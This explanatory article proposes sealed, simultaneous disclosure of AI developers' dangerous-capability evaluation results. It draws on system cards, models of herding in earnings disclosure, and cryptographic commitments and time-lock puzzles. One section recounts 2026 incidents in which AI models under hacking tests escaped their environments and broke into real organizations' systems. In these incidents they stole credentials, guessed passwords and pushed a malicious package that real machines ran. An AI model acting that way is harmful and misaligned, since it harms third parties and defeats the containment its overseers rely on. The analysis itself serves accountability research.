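# Sealed, simultaneous disclosure of dangerous-capability results by AI developers

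## What AI developers report about dangerous capabilities

Sealed, simultaneous disclosure lets several parties publish without any of them reading the others' documents first. Each party locks its document while the others are still hidden, and all the documents open together after a set delay. Sealed-bid auctions are a familiar example. AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable ("frontier") AI models, could in principle disclose their safety results this way. They test whether their models can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, but they publish the results one company at a time, so the second company to publish can read the first company's report before finalizing its own.

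### Tests and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm of this kind. Some evaluations are written exams, while others give the model a practical task on a computer and check whether it succeeds.

Interpreting a dangerous-capability score requires deciding what score is cause for concern. Developers do this in a safety framework, a public document that ties levels of capability to precautions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of them define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs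 them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, shows how the company uses test scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In biology and chemistry, the High threshold means that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's working assumption is that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, especially the unwritten kind, so it runs four tests of that skill. For one test, it wrote 60 multiple-choice questions with the firm Gryphon Scientific. A person would know the answers only from trying the procedure or tracking down someone who had. The pass mark is 80%, which is what experts score as a group when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer.

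Astra scored 63.33%, well short. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and a model may know an answer that it refuses to give. OpenAI therefore also computes a score that counts every refusal as correct, and by that measure Astra reached 90%.

| Test for the High threshold in biology | Questions | Pass line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
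| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passes two of the four tests on its unadjusted scores, and three if refusals are counted as correct. OpenAI used the second count and treated the model as High as a precaution. It added that two of the three passed tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion. The tests for the Critical threshold in biology involve even more discretion. OpenAI retired two of its three old tests and added three new ones, whose pass lines it set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It said these lines were difficult to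 set. Astra did not cross any of them.

Cybersecurity had no single pass mark. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards running code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that memorisation partly explained the score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and exploited that instead. The company then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did far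 better than its predecessor.

OpenAI's own experts then set Astra to attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke the browser in 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while the previous model solved 34, but the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI weighed all this and declared the model Critical, though someone who put more weight on Irregular's last finding might have hesitated.

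Other developers reason differently. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model's chemical and biological risk with that of an earlier model, found it no greater, and applied the same tier of protections it already used for Claude Opus 4.8. *Section 2*, a reader's notes on another Anthropic card, describes a move in February 2026 from yes-or-no thresholds towards an overall assessment of risk. Two companies can therefore report results from the same test but use them differently when judging risk.

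### Who writes the report, who reads it, and when

AI developers write their own reports on dangerous capabilities, usually as system cards. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a system card as a detailed account of its work on the model's safety risks before deployment. Developers do not publish everything. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of a longer internal report on safeguards, leaving out details that could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group received the internal version and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision.

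*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the results of outside audits most commonly reach the public in developers' system cards, which have no common template and often give little detail on the auditors' methods. Some testers publish separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report to the company on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) on December 2, fifteen days later.

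The readers include governments, the developer's own staff and board, customers and independent commentators. Companies promise these groups different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the frameworks scores from 0% to 77% for how firmly they commit the company to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest, with commitments to the public, government bodies, staff and its board. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments in serious cases but did not commit to publishing results. Commentators can respond within days. Four days after OpenAI's newest card came out, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and doubted, without much confidence, that the models belonged at Critical in biology.

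Rivals can also read public reports. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, looked at what companies might disclose even before they train a model. He noted that they may consider training dates commercially sensitive, since a competitor could change its release plans in response, and that they may also consider expected capabilities sensitive.

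A report usually appears with the model because it documents the decision to release. OpenAI's framework forbids the release of a High model until its safeguards are adequate, so the company has to finish that assessment before launch, and it tests versions close to the final one. SecureBio received updated launch candidates only eleven days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The developer chooses the publication date, within any limits set by reporting laws. OpenAI announced its Critical judgement of GPT-6 Astra on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), said that it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen safeguards, and promised further details at launch. The model and its system card came out two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day of that model's release.

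A system card is a web page, so its developer can also edit it after publication. OpenAI revised the alignment section of the Astra card on September 9, and on September 22 it corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test. It disclosed both changes in a change log.

### Sealed envelopes

Doweck and Eyal (2020), in *Multi-Party Timed Commitments*, use the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $70, the winner pays $70. But if a late bidder who wants to help the seller can see both bids, she can bid $99, and the winner then pays $99. Doweck and Eyal call this frontrunning. The old remedy is to collect all the bids in sealed envelopes before opening any of them.

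A cryptographic commitment replaces a sealed envelope with a published number that fixes a message without revealing it. *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (2008) sets out the two properties it needs: the recipient cannot learn the message from the commitment (hiding), and the sender cannot change the message afterwards (binding). Hiding removes a weakness of paper envelopes, which is that the person holding them can peek while secretly working with one bidder. But opening an ordinary commitment requires the sender's cooperation, so a sender who dislikes how things have turned out can refuse.

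Doweck and Eyal designed multi-party timed commitments to prevent both the peeking and the refusal. All participants first commit to their messages with the help of a coordinator they need not trust. After a delay set by the difficulty of a computation, the coordinator opens all the messages together without the participants' help, and anyone can check that the messages match the commitments.

Several AI companies would agree on a round of disclosure. Each would finish a report on its model's dangerous capabilities and commit to it, and no company could read another's report or change its own while the round was open. Once every company had committed and the delay had passed, all the reports would open together, even if a company regretted taking part. Governments and the public would get reports that no company had adjusted in response to the others, provided the companies had not discussed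 their results privately.

### Matching and selective reporting

Two different faults in a report could make such a scheme attractive, and it bears on them very unequally.

Matching means shaping one's own report after seeing a rival's. A developer's model might pass a biology test only if refusals count as correct answers, as Astra did on the 60-question test. The developer might decide that plain scores are fairer and drop the adjustment for refusals if a competitor has just classed a similar model below High, but keep it if the competitor has chosen High and won praise for caution. Either choice is defensible, so the influence is hard to detect from outside. Developers do have the opportunity to match. Anthropic dated its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 September 1, 2026, two days before the Astra card, and both companies reported results on two hacking tests, ExploitBench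 and ExploitGym. The dates are no evidence that either company adjusted anything, but sealing would have removed the opportunity because neither could have read the other's card before finalizing its own.

Selective reporting means choosing which tests, settings or model versions to report because of how their results look, regardless of what rivals report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for what evaluation reports should contain, asks authors whether they tested earlier versions of the model and left the results out, and whether the published figures come from a different version than the one on sale. It also warns of the "file drawer", where evaluations go unreported. Sealing does almost nothing to prevent selective reporting, because a company can drop an embarrassing result before it seals its report. To address this, the company would have to seal its list of planned tests before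 running any of them.

### Has anyone tried it?

No developer or government is known to have proposed or tried sealed joint disclosure of evaluation results. Doweck and Eyal had auctions, exchanges, games and blockchains in mind, so the application to AI is an extrapolation from their work and from what developers now do.

Among related work, *Evaluation Cards* comes closest on the cryptographic side. It lists commitments and fingerprints of unpublished test plans among the mechanisms that could support a report when its author cannot release everything. These mechanisms would bind one author at a time. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) instead discusses commitments as a way to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then serving customers a different one.

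The closest existing practice relies on a trusted outside author rather than cryptography. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR nonpublic information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. Having a single outside author cover all four companies gives them less room to tailor what they report to what the others might say. It also requires them to trust that author with their confidential information. METR noted that, even under this arrangement, some supporting context was removed from the text without a public mark at each omission.

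## How a developer can copy or game a rival's report

A developer that reads a rival's report before finishing its own knows what readers will compare its report with. The simplest thing it can do is copy a figure, such as a pass mark, or an explanation that readers accepted from the rival. It can also publish the result from the test setting whose score is closest to the rival's, or follow the rival's judgement about a capability threshold. And it can hold back an awkward result until another company has published a worse one. None of this requires new tests. By the time a developer writes its report, it often has several scores for the same model on the same test and only has to choose which to publish.

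### One model, three scores

Suppose a developer tests its model on a set of hacking tasks and treats 50% as the score at which it must strengthen its safeguards. The model scores 38% with one attempt at each task, 47% with better software tools, and 58% with those tools and several attempts. All three settings are defensible, because a single attempt resembles casual misuse, a competent attacker would use better tools, and a determined attacker would try more than once. A rival has just published a score of 45% on the same test and concluded that its own model is below the threshold.

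A developer that has scores of 38%, 47% and 58% and wants to look unremarkable will report 47% once it sees that its rival reported 45%. Readers who accepted the rival's conclusion will probably accept the same one from this developer. If it reported 38%, customers might think the model weak, or critics might ask whether the developer had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. If it reported 58%, it would have to pay for safeguards that the rival has avoided.

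The same developer would have reported 38% if the rival had published 36%, and 58% if the rival had published 60%. The two results would be 2 points apart every time, and a reader could easily mistake that for two independent measurements confirming each other.

Sealing makes a developer choose which score to report before it knows its rival's, but it can still guess. Suppose it could defend a score of 38%, 47% or 58%, and thinks the rival is equally likely to report 36%, 45% or 60%. The average gap between the two scores would be about 10 points if it reports 38%, 9 points if it reports 47% and 12 points if it reports 58%. A developer that wants to be close to its rival therefore seals 47%, whatever the rival has sealed. A developer that only wants the lowest score it can defend seals 38%.

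| Rival's score | Report by a developer that has read it and wants to fit in | Sealed report by the same developer | Sealed report by a developer that wants a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 38% | 47% | 38% |
| 45% | 47% | 47% | 38% |
| 60% | 58% | 47% | 38% |

Sealing here only keeps the sealed columns from changing with the rival's score. A developer can still pick 38%, because it had all three scores before sealing. Sealing might even make the published score less informative. If a developer tempted to report 38% had seen the rival's 45%, it might have reported 47% instead to avoid looking evasive. The most useful report would give all three scores, since the threshold falls between two of them.

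### Thresholds and safeguards that depend on rivals

Following a rival's threshold judgement is hard to reconcile with how the companies define their thresholds. The definitions that METR collected in December 2025 mostly compare a model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's equivalent depends on how much harm a model adds to a world without generative AI. A rival's new model changes neither baseline. So if a developer's model scores 58%, and the developer persuades itself that the model is safe after reading that a rival has declared a similar one safe, it has used a consideration that its own definition leaves out.

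All three leading companies have safeguard rules that take rivals' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

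The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If another company passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic changed its approach to thresholds in February 2026, so this provision is better evidence of its reasoning in 2025 than of its current rule. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was looser. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

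Such clauses give a developer a legitimate reason to read its rivals' reports. They also give it a motive to read them uncharitably, because a report that seems to show a dangerous model with weak safeguards could justify weakening the developer's own. During a sealed round, a developer could not use a rival's unopened report this way, but it could still test the rival's model once that model was on sale, so the clauses would still have much of their effect.

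Tying a developer's commitments to what its rivals do can also raise standards. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends conditional commitments for steps that would be burdensome and ineffective for one company to take alone. The company promises to act if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and explains what would count as assurance. For example, a developer could promise to join a round of sealed disclosure if every other frontier developer joins.

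### Why bad news comes in clusters

Companies that report profits face similar temptations. Managers look less responsible for a profit shortfall if they warn of it just after several competitors have issued warnings, because they can then blame conditions that affect the whole industry. In *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, Tse and Tucker (2010) used duration analysis, a statistical method for studying what affects the time until an event, and found that firms bring their warnings forward after their peers have warned.

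That pattern could arise without herding. A fall in demand might hit every company in the same month, or a company might learn something about its own prospects from another's warning. Tse and Tucker controlled for both explanations in several tests and concluded that herding was the main cause.

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) offers a theoretical explanation for why bad news clusters when good news doesn't. In its model, investors don't know whether a manager has learned anything yet, so a manager with poor news can stay silent and pass for one who has no news. Managers with fairly good news may also wait. Disclosure is irreversible, as Acharya explains in a summary of the paper, so a manager who speaks now gives up the chance that public news about the market will raise the share price first. If the public news is bad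 enough, investors lower their valuations of the silent companies, and a manager whose own news is only mediocre does better by releasing it at once. Good public news slows disclosure. The clustering appears only if companies can disclose before the public news arrives.

For AI developers, a rival's alarming report could have the same effect as the bad market news. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has run a particular test, so a developer with an awkward result could keep quiet, then publish once a rival's worse result has led readers to expect trouble everywhere. In a sealed round, the developer couldn't choose when to publish the results it had put in its report, though it could still skip the round.

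The order of reports can also change the figures in them. *Sequential Reporting Bias* (Aghamolla, Guttman and Petrov, 2021) models two companies whose true values are correlated. Each manager receives a signal equal to her own company's true value plus random error. The managers then publish reports, either simultaneously or one after the other. Each manager wants a high share price, but she faces a penalty that rises ever more steeply as her report moves away from the truth. Investors set each company's price at its expected value, given both reports.

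When they report in turn, the manager who goes second learns from the first report and relies less on her own signal. Suppose that the true values and the errors all have a variance of 1, that the two values have a correlation of 0.8, and that the second manager sees the first manager's signal exactly. Her best estimate of her company's value then changes from 0.50 times her own signal to about 0.40 times her own plus 0.24 times the other. In the paper, the shift is smaller because the first report reveals the first manager's signal only imperfectly. Her estimate becomes more accurate, but her report adds less to what investors learned from the first. They are also still unsure how far she has distorted it, so they end up knowing less than if both managers had reported at the same time.

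In this model, the manager who reports first always distorts her report more than she would under simultaneous reporting. The second report is less informative, so investors put more weight on the first, and she gains more by inflating it. The second manager may distort more or less, depending on the conditions. Sealing might therefore improve the first report as well as the second.

The economic model applies only partly to AI. Two frontier models are often alike, so a developer can learn something about its own model from a rival's score. But developers care about more than share prices, and a high score on a hacking test can both impress customers and worry governments, so it isn't obvious whether a developer would want to overstate or understate its score.

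There is also some evidence that companies adjust real figures after seeing others'. Aghamolla and colleagues cite four studies whose findings are consistent with companies that report later changing their earnings after industry leaders announce. One of these, by Gong and colleagues in 2019, studied companies that judge their managers' performance against competitors'. On average, these companies reported about two weeks after their early-announcing peers, which was long enough for last-minute accounting changes. The two days between Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards in September 2026 would have left little time for new tests, but a developer can choose a different setting or rewrite a conclusion in an afternoon.

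### One faulty test, four announcements

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each had to decide when to disclose the embarrassing news that their models had broken into real organizations' systems. The break-ins happened during hacking exercises run by Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open.

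The first announcement followed a separate incident, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. OpenAI's models had escaped from another test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records for anything similar on July 23 and eventually checked 141,006 test runs. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the one Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

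On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) published its account on August 4. Meta followed on August 5, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Two days later, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

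Google confirmed on September 18, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular told Sabin that the cause was the same as in the other AI labs' incidents and that it had notified the "relevant labs" in late July.

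| Developer | How it learned of its incidents | Public account | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, July 23–24 | July 30 | 6 days |
| OpenAI | Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
| Meta | Irregular, late July | August 5 | About a week |
| Google | Irregular, late July | September 18 | About seven weeks |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, describes a vendor informing four developers, which then disclosed separately. That seems wrong for Anthropic, which found its incidents itself and wrote that neither company had known of the open connection until then. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after Anthropic messaged Irregular, so Anthropic's search may well have prompted the other notices, though neither company has said so.

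The case shows how much freedom developers have over when to disclose. Companies that learned of the same fault within about a week of each other took between six days and seven weeks to tell the public. Anthropic published first, so every other company could read at least one rival's account before publishing its own.

The four companies' accounts sound alike, but truthful descriptions of one fault would be similar without any copying. Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. OpenAI and Meta blamed a misconfigured test. Google spoke of "mistaken identity" and denied that the episode showed misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Verge and the Journal. Irregular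 also gave a similar explanation, telling Martin that the first three companies' cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

The timing doesn't suggest herding either. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's bad news, much as Acharya and his co-authors would predict, but the manager in their model already has the information and is waiting for a good moment to release it, whereas Anthropic says it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI and Meta made their announcements about a week after Irregular's notices, which is enough to explain why the two came so close together.

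Google's behavior fits the herding account worst. A company looking for cover would have published in early August, when three rivals had just admitted to the same thing, but Google stayed silent for six more weeks. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure. That explanation is convenient for Google. A hope that nobody would find out would explain the delay equally well, and neither explanation involves copying a rival.

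Anthropic's post is the one clear case of a report shaped by a rival's. In it, Anthropic openly listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's at Hugging Face. Its models had gone through an open connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic had also found its own incidents through a proactive review, and its newest model had stopped when it realized the target was real. Readers may have found the comparison useful, but it also flattered Anthropic, which could make it only because OpenAI had published first.

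Sealed disclosure would have helped less than the seven-week spread suggests. It would have given every participating company the same release date, but Google saw nothing that needed disclosing and could have sealed a report that omitted the incidents. OpenAI heard about related incidents at other companies from Irregular, which sealing the reports would not have prevented.

### What later developers learn from earlier ones

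The Irregular case is also the best argument for letting developers publish one after another. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The two affected organizations it had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins. If OpenAI had sealed its account for 30 days, Anthropic would have had no public prompt to look until August 20, and the faulty tests might have kept running.

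Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky outside tests, when it allows internet access and when a test must stop. Irregular began writing a guide to running such tests safely. By late August, developers and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

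Rivals can also learn from ordinary evaluation reports, though the lessons are less urgent. For example, any developer that reads how OpenAI checked Astra for memorized answers can run the same check on its own model. A rival's score can also expose a mistake. If a developer's model scores 20 points below a similar one, the developer may have a broken test and would do better to find out before publishing. The second manager in Aghamolla and colleagues' model benefits in this way.

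Developers could keep much of this benefit by sealing only their scores and threshold judgements, and publishing incident warnings and improvements to test methods immediately. However, the sealed and published information is not always easy to separate. OpenAI built its new version of ExploitBench because it doubted Astra's perfect score on the old one. A developer that explained such a change during a sealed round would reveal much of its result.

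## Sealing one report with hashes and time-lock puzzles

A developer can seal a single report with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. The developer could publish the hash today and the report in a month, and anyone could then hash the report and check that the hashes match.

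### Why a bare score needs a random string

A hash protects a short message poorly. Suppose a developer hashes only its score, 47%. There are only 101 whole percentages, so a rival can hash them all in well under a second and find the match. Even a much longer list can be searched quickly. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, pointed out in 2012 that a laptop can hash all one billion possible Social Security numbers in the time it takes to get a coffee.

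The remedy is to hash the score together with a long random string. *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023) writes the result as c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, m is the message (here, the score) and r is the random string. The developer first publishes c, then opens the commitment by publishing m and r so that anyone can recompute c. A rival who suspects that the score is 47% can no longer test that guess without also guessing r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values if it consists of 256 random bits.

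Rotem's security proof treats H as if its outputs were random. On that assumption, a rival who makes 10³⁰ guesses has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷ of guessing r. The developer might try to cheat by searching for two different scores and strings that give the same hash. This is more likely to work, because any two attempts might match, but for a 256-bit hash the chance after 10³⁰ attempts is still about 10⁻¹⁷.

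A full report is harder to guess than a score. But if it follows the template of the developer's last report, a rival may be able to guess everything except a few figures, so the developer should add a random string to the report too.

### Copying a figure without reading it

Sealing should stop a developer from shaping its report to fit a rival's, but some commitment schemes let a developer match a rival's figure without seeing it. Dwork and Naor illustrate the problem with a coin toss in *Non-Malleability*. Two players each send a judge an encrypted 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if their numbers agree and 1 if they differ. If the second player can turn the first player's message into a new encryption of the same number, the result is always 0, even though he doesn't know which number he sent.

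Pedersen commitments have this weakness. To commit to a message m, the developer picks a random number r and publishes the remainder when gᵐ × hʳ is divided by p, where g, h and the prime p are public.

With p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, suppose a developer wants to commit to its model having passed 4 dangerous-capability tests. It picks the random number r = 3, computes 2⁴ × 3³ = 432, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 18. A rival that wants to look slightly safer halves this and publishes 9. Since 2³ × 3³ = 216 also leaves a remainder of 9, the rival has committed to 3 passed tests without knowing the first developer's count. Once the first developer opens its commitment and reveals its random number, the rival opens its own with the same random number.

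*Efficient and Non-Interactive Non-Malleable Commitment* (Di Crescenzo, Katz and colleagues) describes the same attack in an auction, where a bidder commits to exactly one more than a rival's bid, without being able to read it. A scheme is non-malleable if seeing one commitment doesn't help anybody commit to a related message. The paper makes Pedersen's scheme non-malleable by adding a tag, a check value that the committer computes from the commitment using secret numbers. A rival that alters the commitment but keeps the original secret numbers can't compute the new tag. If the rival picks new secret numbers, the scheme makes it build its commitment from different public values, so the original commitment doesn't help.

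Hash commitments resist this kind of alteration as long as the hash function behaves like a random function, because the hash of "47" and r then has no useful relation to the hash of "46" and r. But a rival could still publish a developer's hash as its own, wait for the developer to open it, and claim the same contents. Each developer can prevent this by putting its name inside the sealed file, since a copied report would name the original developer.

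Altering a commitment without reading it would also be less useful against a long report than against a bid. Subtracting one from the number that encodes a whole document would garble its last character and leave the scores unchanged. The danger would return if developers were asked to seal each score separately, which is tempting because it makes the results easier to compare.

### Anthropic's ledger of sealed findings

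Anthropic already publishes thousands of commitments, but they cover software flaws, not evaluation reports. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published 15 hashes of flaw reports and attack programs. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They noted in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

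Anthropic expanded this into a public ledger in May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) counted up to 1,611 entries the day after the launch. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349. Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a file describing one flaw. The public can see more about a flaw as it moves towards disclosure.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
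|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | Hash and commitment date |
| After it tells them | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to the details |
| Withdrawn before the details came out | Hash and commitment date, struck through |

To check an entry, a reader downloads the original file once it is public, hashes it and compares the result with the ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the file includes the flaw's title, location and description, steps to reproduce it, and a hash of the program that demonstrates it. The list doesn't mention a random string, and without one, a hash hides a message only if the message is unpredictable, according to lecture slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university. Most of these files probably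 are unpredictable, because an attacker would have to guess the exact wording of the description. A file with many blank fields would be easier to guess, and a short table of test scores would be easier still.

Anthropic can withdraw an entry at any stage. It may do so because it has retracted the finding, somebody already knew of the flaw, or an edit to the file produced a new hash and entry. The old hash stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn. These are ordinary reasons, and the company has been open about mistakes. Its November 2 update lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

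In a round of sealed evaluation reports, though, withdrawals would create a loophole. The developer that could defend a score of 38%, 47% or 58% could seal a report for each score, wait for its rivals' reports to open, then open whichever of its own looked best beside them and withdraw the other two. If withdrawn hashes stayed on the list, readers would know about the other two reports, but the developer could say they were drafts. To close the loophole, the rules would have to limit each developer to one sealed report per round and ban withdrawals.

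Only Anthropic can open an entry, however long it has been on the ledger. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that nearly three weeks after launch, the ledger still showed details of only 27 flaws, the same number as on its first day. Ten unopened entries had passed the 90-day mark in Anthropic's disclosure policy, and another 168 would reach it within a month. The policy allows extensions, so the ten delays may not have broken it.

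Details of many more flaws have since come out. By November 2 the dashboard listed more than 90 entries from CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, including one that Garrity had noticed was missing. Anthropic has a good reason to control when the ledger opens. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by then, it knew of fixes for only 629, and a ledger that opened automatically would have revealed the rest to attackers. A developer whose evaluation report looks bad beside its rivals' would also have a reason to keep it sealed, but a much worse one.

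### Who vouches for the date

In a sealed round, readers need to know that every developer had committed before any report became readable. Anthropic takes the commitment dates on its ledger from its own records, and it warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Readers therefore have to take Anthropic's word for when it committed to a finding.

Each version of the dashboard also carries a hash of its own data. Anyone who saved an old version could use the hash to show that Anthropic later changed a figure, but Anthropic publishes that hash too. Coopersmith's email is better evidence because he works for Oracle and sent it to a public mailing list. The email independently dates the size of the ledger, but not any particular hash.

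An independent timestamp would provide that date for each hash. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes an agent that receives the hash of a document and signs it with the current time. The agent never sees the document, but readers have to trust the agent's clock and honesty.

A public blockchain can reduce the need for that trust. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) proposes recording hashes in Bitcoin's chain of transactions, which many unrelated computers store and check. If a block contains the hash of a report, the report must have existed before that block. Recording can take hours, so a developer couldn't leave it until the last minute. The proposal is one person's submission to the internet's standards process and has no official standing. The September 2026 version claims to prove only that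 a file existed at a certain time, not who wrote it or how good it is.

Such timestamps would let a reader confirm that a developer had fixed its report before its rivals' reports opened. The reader still couldn't tell whether the developer had also timestamped other versions anonymously elsewhere. This is another reason for a round to accept only hashes that developers submit under their own names before the deadline.

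### What a list of hashes gives away

A public list of hashes can reveal a lot even if every file on it stays secret. Garrity used the dates on Anthropic's ledger to work out which entries would soon be overdue. He also used the number of flaws reported in roughly 60 days to estimate that the company would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog.

The number of reports a developer sealed could reveal how many models it was testing, and the dates could hint at when it planned to release them. Companies may regard this timing as commercially sensitive, as Belfield noted of training dates. A developer could disguise the pattern by publishing a hash every day, mostly of random strings. But it could then pass off an abandoned report as a dummy, and the public would lose one of the list's main benefits. If each developer sealed exactly one report in a round, the list would reveal little beyond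 who had joined and when.

### A puzzle that takes a month to solve

A developer that has published only a hash of its report can keep the report secret indefinitely. To prevent this, the developer would have to seal the report in a form that others can eventually open without its help.

To delay decryption, Rivest and colleagues wanted a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before, so that extra computers would be of little use. They rejected the alternative of encrypting with a deliberately short key that a computer could find by trying every key. If a developer sealed its report with a key that took one computer about a month to find this way, a thousand computers could share out the keys and finish a thousand times faster, and even a single computer might find the right key early by luck.

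Their time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. In a small version, a developer picks two secret primes, 11 and 23, and publishes their product, N = 253. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 253. For example, squaring 16 gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3.

| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
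| Result | 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 236 | 36 | 31 | 202 | 71 |

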